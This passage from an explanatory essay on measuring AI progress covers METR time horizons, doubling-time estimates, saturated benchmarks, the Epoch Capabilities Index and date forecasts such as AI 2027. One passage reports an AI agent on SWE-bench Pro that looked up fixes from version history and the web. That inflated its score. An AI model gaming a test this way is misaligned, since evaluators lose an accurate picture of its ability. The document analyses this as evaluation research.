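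Because the slope is low, the task length depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For Opus 4.6, it is about 12 hours at a 50% chance of success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. By the same formula, it is more than 120 hours at 20%. Someone who can check the AI's work and throw away the failures might reasonably use the 12-hour figure, but the 70-minute figure is more relevant to someone who needs the work to be right most of the time.

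In METR's original research, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and both grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%. But by late 2025 the gap was almost elevenfold for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so most of its improvement was on long tasks that it still often failed.

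People who want to hand over work without checking it would need a much higher success rate, perhaps 99%. The formula gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but this estimate is very unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could completely change the result.

### How people misread the number

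A time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, not by how long the AI works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in only a few. Running all night does not show that an agent has a long horizon, since it may spend the night on easy work or make no progress.

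A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which are not a 1,000-hour task because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. METR has in mind something more like fixing a complicated computer system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it try again would therefore help with only some of its failures, because its failures on the tasks it always fails aren't due to chance.

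### The series from GPT-4 onwards

In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the tasks it removed or changed were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. To calculate an interval, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs, recalculates the horizon for each sample, and takes the middle 95% of the results. A wide interval means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

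| Model | Released | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
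| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 719 (about 300–4,000) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | by May 2026 | – | at least 960 |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 predate March 2026, when METR corrected a calculation error that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours.

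METR's measurements became less precise as the models improved. With TH1, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. The long tasks added in TH1.1 reduced this to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and the upper end of its interval is more than five times its estimate.

Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, so that it can place the model's horizon between them. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left to show where its abilities end. Its estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months before. Lee thinks nobody can tell whether that apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident. David Rein, a METR researcher, also warned that the measurement was extremely noisy.

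The suite could not reliably measure Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the model to the chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The agents' failures show some of the reasons for the longer horizons. For the original research, METR's staff read 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its runs, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite fair to o1, because it failed on harder tasks. METR concluded that newer models had become much better at using tools and recovering from mistakes, which matters more the longer a task goes on.

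### Turning the series into a doubling time

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its logarithm rises along a straight line. METR therefore fits such a line to its data:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

h doubles each time log₂ h rises by one, so the doubling time is 1/b. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbolic curve to the horizon itself, but the exponential trend fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than either.

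The first and last models in the original research give a rough check on the growth rate. In that analysis, GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, has a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, has one of 110 minutes. The horizon thus grew 3,300-fold, or by 11.7 doublings, in about 2,250 days, which is one doubling every 193 days. METR's fitted line uses all the leading models and gives a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. The fitted time is a little longer because o3 lies above the line.

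METR is more confident in this rate than in the horizon of any particular model. Tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for AI, so a suite with unusually easy tasks would make every model's horizon too long but leave the growth rate about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for errors in the human times, also found that individual horizons were much less stable than the doubling time, which moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

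### Why there are several doubling times

These checks hold the period fixed. Changing the period makes a much bigger difference, as METR's results of January 2026 show:

| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

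The last column converts each doubling time into yearly growth. METR did not retest pre-2023 models on TH1.1, so the first TH1.1 figure combines those models' old results with the new ones.

The horizon would grow about 13-fold in two years at the 2019 rate and about 300-fold at the 2024 rate. Both numbers come from the same organisation and method, and largely the same data, so anyone who quotes METR's doubling time should also give the starting year.

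The doubling time is 207 days in the 2025 research and 196 days in the table. Both figures use TH1, and they differ only because the later one includes newer models. The original calculation had 12 leading models, and by January 2026 METR had 17, including several above the earlier trend.

The choice of starting model can change the measured doubling time, as the GPT-4 rows in the table of horizons show. From the original GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the TH1.1 horizon doubled about 6.5 times in 986 days, or once every 151 days. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had almost the same horizon as the original, so starting there leaves the number of doublings nearly unchanged but shortens the period by about eight months, and the doubling time drops to 116 days. Both starting points are valid, but the horizon hardly moved in 2023 and then rose quickly, and a single doubling time averages over both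 periods.

This leaves a choice between a long period, which may include conditions that no longer apply, and a short one, which has few models in it. Only three models on the long trend, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, are from before 2023, but they cover more than half of the time between 2019 and the end of 2025, so they strongly influence the slope. The trend since 2024 excludes them, but METR gives no confidence interval for it. Only 11 models on TH1.1 were the best available when they were released, and that count includes models from 2023.

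The estimated growth rate also depends on the tasks. Between TH1 and TH1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although most of the models were the same. The new suite lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5, a later model, by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It considers the new suite better overall, but it had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so the two suites don't measure exactly the same thing.

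METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the same TH1 tasks, this change lowered o3's estimated horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. Both shifts are well within the confidence intervals, so a gap of 20% or 30% between two models on the chart may mean nothing. METR attributes most of the difference between the two suites to the tasks and to chance.

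The acceleration also appears on the older suite, TH1, where the doubling time falls from 196 days to 165 and then to 109 as the starting year moves from 2019 to 2024. So there is fairly good evidence that horizons have grown faster since 2024, but only weak evidence for any exact rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January results, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year corresponds to a doubling time of 110 days, which is between METR's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

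### Other sets of tasks

METR also applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's own tasks.

Differences in how task length was measured may explain some of the difference in doubling times. For SWE-bench Verified, engineers estimated how long a problem would take someone who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. The professionals METR hired had to do that reading during the task. Reading the code takes up a larger share of a short task than of a long one, so leaving it out shortens the easy tasks proportionally more. This puts easy and hard tasks further apart on the scale, which makes the same improvement in AI look like faster growth. METR's test is therefore stronger evidence for an exponential trend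 than for the shorter doubling time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that developed the testing software METR now uses, separately measures task length for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. In May 2026, the newest models were above its earlier trend. The institute chooses its own tasks, so that result can't be due to an oddity in METR's selection. But cybersecurity is one of the three main fields in METR's suite, so the agreement between the two is little evidence about work outside software.

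### TH2

By the spring of 2026, METR had too few hard tasks left. On 20 November it published results from a new suite, TH2, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's reporting. METR also added more open-ended work, including tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse than on coding.

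For the long tasks, METR relies on estimates of how long people would need, which is hard to avoid because timing people is expensive. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at a task that takes a month, or 167 working hours. If half the attempts failed, as they did on HCAST and RE-Bench, it would have to pay for about six attempts, or 1,000 hours of skilled work, which is 40% of all the human time behind TH1.

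METR had already moved toward using estimated human times. In TH1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. This matters because the time horizon was appealing for comparing AI with people who had actually done the work. For the longest tasks, the range the newest models have reached, the comparison is now mostly with an expert's estimate of how long the work would take.

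METR also changed the statistical model it uses to turn results into horizons. Across TH1.1 and TH2 together, it reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth a year. This falls between the 131 and 89 days METR reported in January, so it supports the faster growth of recent years but is not evidence of further acceleration.

Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 changed the slope even though most of the models stayed the same, so a trend that combines the two suites calls for some care. The figures are also easy to mix up. Newsroom America writes that METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months, but the figure in March 2025 was seven months.

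## What do saturated benchmarks show?

Other organisations besides METR have run short of hard tasks. Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, and within a year or two the best models often come so close to 100% that their scores no longer show which is better. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Aschenbrenner's case for rapid progress relied partly on how fast MATH became saturated, and newer benchmarks have become saturated too. But the speed of saturation is harder to interpret than a growing time horizon.

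### Why a percentage makes a poor trend line

A benchmark score measured as a percentage can't go above 100, and it usually rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when the underlying progress is steady. A time horizon has no such ceiling and can keep doubling, because tasks can always be longer.

Suppose the best model's odds of answering a question correctly quadruple every six months. If the first score is 2%, the next five are about 8%, 25%, 57%, 84% and 95%. Someone who drew a line through the first two would expect scores to take another eight years to reach 100%. A line through the third and fourth gives 89% six months later and an impossible 121% six months after that. Someone who saw only the last two scores might think AI progress was slowing down.

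Extrapolating the odds instead of the percentage avoids this problem in theory, but it doesn't work when scores are close to 100%. A model that gets 40 of 41 questions right has odds of 40 to 1. If it also gets the last one right, its odds are infinite, so one badly written question can decide the result.

A saturated benchmark shows at least that AI systems could do tasks of that kind, in that test set-up, by the date it was saturated. The score doesn't show how much harder the tasks could have been before the systems failed, or which of two models near the top is better.

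How long a benchmark takes to saturate also depends on how hard its designers made it. They usually want questions that current models fail, so the first scores are low. If scores then climb quickly, AI may have improved a great deal, or the questions may have been only slightly too hard for the earlier models.

### Three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Later score | Time between |
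|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | below 1% | 62.7%, September 2026 | under 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 98% on a corrected set, September 2026 | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | below 10% | 53%, June 2026 | about 17 months |

**ARC-AGI** is a series of tests of how well a system can learn something new. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols, and gives the player no instructions. The player has to find out by trial what each action does and what counts as winning, then make a plan.

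*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the series, describes the model's results. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public before the launch, and people could solve every game. It used the median number of actions among the people who finished each level as a baseline, so it can measure how efficiently an AI learns as well as whether it finishes.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on the same games because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses (another word for scaffolds):

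- With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra scored 62.7%. The model gets all the information it needs to solve a game, but it has to decide what to write down in notes for later turns.
- With the Provider Adapter harness, it scored 99.9%. This one uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit.

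Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every reasoning setting, including none, but only 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. On the games it solved with both, it used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

Either score can be defended. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a paying customer gets, and it lets the model remember its earlier reasoning, as human players do. The Standard harness is the right one for a trend, because the set-up stays the same from model to model. Many people compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from two months earlier, had scored on the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as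 the fair comparison. OpenAI had already shown how much the same two features matter for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could finish the games. ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

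**FrontierMath** is Epoch AI's collection of original maths problems, nearly all of them unpublished. Tier 4, the hardest part, contains research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run code while it works and must submit a short program that returns the answer. A computer can then mark the answer, but nobody checks a proof.

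Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems, or 13%, in October 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was below 10% in early 2026, but by June its successor Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% for the model. The corrected set has 43 problems, and Epoch AI normally tests models on the 41 that aren't public. Astra probably missed just one of those, since 40 out of 41 is 97.6%.

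GPT-5 Pro's results show no sign that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems inflated the model's score. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of those 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved at least once five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had access to (11%). Such access also becomes less of a concern as scores approach 100%, because a model that misses only one problem must have solved all, or all but one, of the problems its developer hadn't seen.

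**Humanity's Last Exam** consists of expert-written questions from many academic fields, and scores on it have risen more slowly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 53% in June, more than seven points ahead of the next model. The true figure may be a little higher, because refusals and fallbacks affected 9% of the tasks.

Odds give a fairer comparison between Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath than percentage points do. The best model's odds of success grew about tenfold in 17 months on Humanity's Last Exam, and more than 700-fold in 14 months on FrontierMath Tier 4. One possible reason is that Humanity's Last Exam requires a lot of obscure knowledge, which reasoning for longer can't supply. On a separate test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis generally finds that larger open models (which anyone can download) are more accurate.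 If the need for such knowledge is the reason, the gap reflects what each benchmark tests, and citing only the benchmarks with the fastest gains will overstate how quickly AI is improving overall.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

When a benchmark is nearly saturated, faulty questions account for much of the remaining gap to a perfect score. A wrong answer key marks a strong model's correct answer as wrong, but it hardly affects a weak model, which would have missed the question anyway. Such faults therefore flatten the trend in scores near the top.

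Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI fixed 12 problems and removed seven of the original 50. The corrections raised all scores but left the rankings largely unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

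So the climb from 5% to 98% compares two different sets of problems, and a small part of it comes from the corrections. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% on the full set would have scored only about 8% on the sound ones.

The faults in SWE-bench Verified matter more. METR also applied its method to this benchmark of real software problems. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The AI is given the report and the old code, and it passes if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. In the six months up to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which could easily look like AI reaching a limit.

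OpenAI, which created the benchmark, investigated this slowdown in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too strict and rejected fixes that worked. For example, one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements that weren't in the description. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

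The 59.4% applies to the 138 difficult tasks, not to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that could pass only the remaining tasks would score at most about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, was already close to that, so the slowdown is weak evidence that AI coding had stopped improving.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The tasks come from public code that AI developers also train on, so a model may have seen the solution. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one task included details from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in many different ways, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this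 when given only the task's ID.

Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point gain of the previous half-year. This doesn't show that the gain came from memory, since earlier models may have remembered some solutions too. But leaked solutions make the trend steeper when newer models have seen more of them, and the faulty tests were making it flatter. Nobody has measured both effects well enough to work out the real rate of improvement.

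OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken.

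Only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have lenient tests that accept an incomplete fix. OpenAI's agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% in it. Lenient tests, unlike strict ones, raise scores. They probably raise the starting score as well as the latest one, so they steepen the trend less than a leak that only newer models can exploit.

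AI agents can also look up answers during the test. Researchers at Cursor, which makes AI coding software, examined the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had completed on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of them, the agent had retrieved the fix from the project's version history or the public web, according to Hyrax (2026), another software company. When the researchers sealed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

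The drop is much smaller than one might expect from the 63%. Retrieved answers accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them so easily. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself, but took the quicker option of looking up the answers. Still, 14 points is a quarter of the eight-month gain on this benchmark, and agents will probably get better at finding answers as their other abilities improve. This would steepen the trend unless testers stop agents from finding the answers.

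### Joining many tests into one scale

Benchmarks fall out of use so quickly that few cover more than two or three years. In September 2026 OpenAI led its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists nine tests from the charts for that release, and neither benchmark is among them.

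The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It uses the same S-shaped curve as METR's time horizons:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable.

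The ECI researchers estimate C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit all the scores, because they have no outside measure of difficulty like METR's human times.

To see how this joins two tests, suppose an older model scores 50% on an easy test and 5% on a hard one, and both tests have the same slope. A newer model scores 50% on the hard test but doesn't take the easy one, because everyone has stopped using it.

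On the hard test, the older model's odds of success are 1 to 19 and the newer model's are 1 to 1, so the newer model's odds are 19 times as high. On the easy test, the older model's odds are 1 to 1, so the newer model's should be 19 to 1, a 95% success rate.

The easy test was nearly saturated, so only the hard test can measure much further progress. The older model's scores on both tests show how far apart they are in difficulty, which would be impossible if every model scored zero on the hard test. With enough models that have taken more than one test, the researchers can link two benchmarks even if no model has taken both.

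Epoch AI sets the point scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table lists scores for some of the leading models, with 90% confidence intervals where available.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
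| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Growth sped up at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. A later Epoch AI analysis puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Like METR's method, the ECI's doesn't assume steady growth, because it doesn't use release dates or compute.

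The rate before 2024 is much less certain than the rate since. Epoch AI warns against relying on scores from before 2023, yet the figure of 8 points a year depends heavily on them. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score rose by only 1.4 points, so starting the count at GPT-4 would show a far greater acceleration. Time horizons also hardly changed in 2023, which suggests the pause was real, although the two measures cover many of the same models and some of the same skills.

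At 14 points a year, one point is about 26 days of progress. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, or more than five months, so the index can't show which of several recent models is best. It is more useful for following the leading models over a few years. The index combines many benchmarks, which reduces the effect of one bad test but not of a fault they share, such as leaked answers in training data.

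ECI points are units on an arbitrary scale, not percentages. If Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150, the index would be rising by 28 points a year, but the models would be the same. A ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, but it may make little difference to the work people can hand over at one level and a great deal at another. At its recent rate, the ECI would reach about 213 by the end of 2029, and nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

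## How is a trend turned into a date?

Time horizons are easier to turn into a date than index points, because people can compare hours of work with a job. Anyone who extends the trend still has to choose a starting value, the shape of the curve, and the horizon at which AI could do the job. METR's measurements help with the starting value and, less reliably, the shape, but not with the required horizon, which depends on an argument about the job.

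### From a week of work to a year

Faisal (2026) reports that in November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* is a summary of press coverage of METR's update. If a working week means 40 hours at METR's usual 50% success rate, the trend line starts at 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra.

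In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. Naam also describes a rule of thumb that equates five points on the ECI with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At the index's recent growth of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, fairly close to METR's 3.6.

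Suppose the job requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 40) = log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6

At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 20 months and ends in May 2028. The table shows the same calculation for other doubling times and required horizons.

| Growth from 40 hours in September 2026 | A month of work (167 hours) | A year (2,000 hours) | Ten years (20,000 hours) |
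|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| Doubles every 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| Doubles every 7 months | November 2027 | December 2029 | November 2031 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less than the last | April 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 |

Uncertainty in the starting value changes the date less than requiring more reliability does. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original research, wrote for METR in January 2026 that its estimates had historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. A factor of two is one doubling, which moves the dates in the first row by 3.6 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon about ten times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the same is true of Astra, requiring 80% success adds 3.3 doublings, or about a year.

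The required horizon matters even more. In the first row, raising it from a month of work to ten years makes the date 25 months later, and forecasters disagree over much of that range. Part of the problem is that nobody has precisely defined a very long horizon. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or could replace a person on it only with the usual feedback from a manager. METR's tasks at the time involved no exchanges with a person, so its data can't show which is true.

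Ajeya Cotra suspects that a fairly short horizon might be enough for a lot of software work. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she argues that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share the fixing of one bug, but a team can split a month-long project and nearly always splits one that takes years. If that is right, AI agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on any project, with some acting as managers and assigning work to the rest. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

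Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sets a much higher threshold. In August 2025 he guessed that even after AI could complete month-long benchmark tasks 80% of the time, it would need about two more years to automate research engineering fully. That estimate already allowed for AI speeding up its own development. More precise measurements of today's models would not settle his disagreement with another experienced forecaster, who thinks that two weeks of work, at lower reliability, might be enough for some large projects.

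### When each doubling is faster than the last

In the last row of the table, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24 and the third 2.92. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With d at 3.6 months and r at 0.9, the 5.6 doublings to a work-year take 16 months, compared with 20 at a constant rate. The gap then widens quickly because, as n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches d / (1 − r), which is 36 months. Unlike an ordinary exponential curve, which stays finite at every date, this curve therefore passes every possible task length, including a century or a million years, by September 2029.

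The end date depends heavily on r. The curve would reach infinity in September 2032 if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and in March 2028 if each took 20% less. Yet the fourth doubling would take 3.1 months at 5% and 2.6 months at 10%. Nobody could reliably detect a difference of two weeks on a chart where each point may be wrong by a factor of two. For this reason, METR's researchers left such a curve out of their original forecast. They saw no way to choose between 10% and 20% without relying heavily on their prior beliefs.

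Daniel Kokotajlo argued for superexponential growth as soon as METR published its chart. He reasoned that an AGI, by definition, can do anything a professional can do, so no task is too long for it and its horizon is infinite. He found it absurd that an AI could reliably do ten-year tasks but need four more doublings, over two more years, to do 160-year ones.

Other forecasters pointed out that METR times only the people who succeed. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, so it would be strange to say that a mathematician can prove it in seven years. An AI with a ten-year horizon on METR's definition might already match the best people, in which case the curve would not have to reach infinity. The argument from definition doesn't clearly support earlier dates either. If a forecaster had thought a ten-year horizon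 was enough for AGI and then learned that AGI required an infinite one, they would have to choose a later date.

Kokotajlo also argued from the skills that long tasks require. If an AI can do one-hour tasks but not ten-hour tasks, it must lack some skill that matters only for the longer ones, such as keeping track of which parts of a job are finished. He expects people need many extra skills to go from an hour's work to a day's, but very few to go from one year to ten. An AI that gained skills at a steady rate would then pass through the longer horizons faster and faster. This seems a better argument, but it depends on the steady rate. Skills for long projects may be slower to learn because good examples of year-long work are scarce. An AI can also have a skill to some degree without being as good at it as a person.

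Cotra also describes a proposal by her METR colleague Tom Cunningham that the time a large team needs to finish a task may be a better guide to its difficulty than the time one person needs. The two times were nearly the same for METR's tasks in early 2026, which ran to about 20 hours, but they can be very different for a project that would take one person a year. If AI improves steadily as measured by team time, METR's horizon, which uses one person's time, would start to grow superexponentially at about that point. A one-year horizon would then be less impressive than it sounds, because many year-long projects would be little harder than projects of a few weeks.

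The data don't yet show whether growth is exponential or superexponential. In 2025 Greenblatt thought that an ordinary exponential still fitted well. He expected task length to double every 170 days, and put the chance at 10% or 15% that superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast before AI reached month-long tasks at 80% reliability. He thought Kokotajlo would say 35%. METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days is shorter than Greenblatt expected, but not by half. It is an average over several years, so it can't show whether doubling times are still getting shorter.

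### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then advances to superintelligence over the course of 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and accepted that any one detail might be unlikely.

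One of the forecasts behind the scenario used time horizons much as the worked example above does. The forecasters started from METR's 80% horizon, chose the horizon at which AI could replace a company's best programmers, and calculated how long the doublings in between would take. They used a range for each input, so they got a range of dates. They allowed for both ordinary exponential growth and growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and they adjusted the pace for the help that AI would give its own developers.

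The blogger titotal published a long critique of this forecast in June 2025. A central complaint was that the superexponential version gives an early date almost regardless of the starting value. If the best AI in September 2026 had a horizon of 40 seconds instead of 40 hours, the curve in the table's last row would still reach a work-year in March 2029, only 14 months later. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be three and a half years. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. titotal also objected that the forecasters had little evidence for this shape and that their curve fitted METR's earlier data badly.

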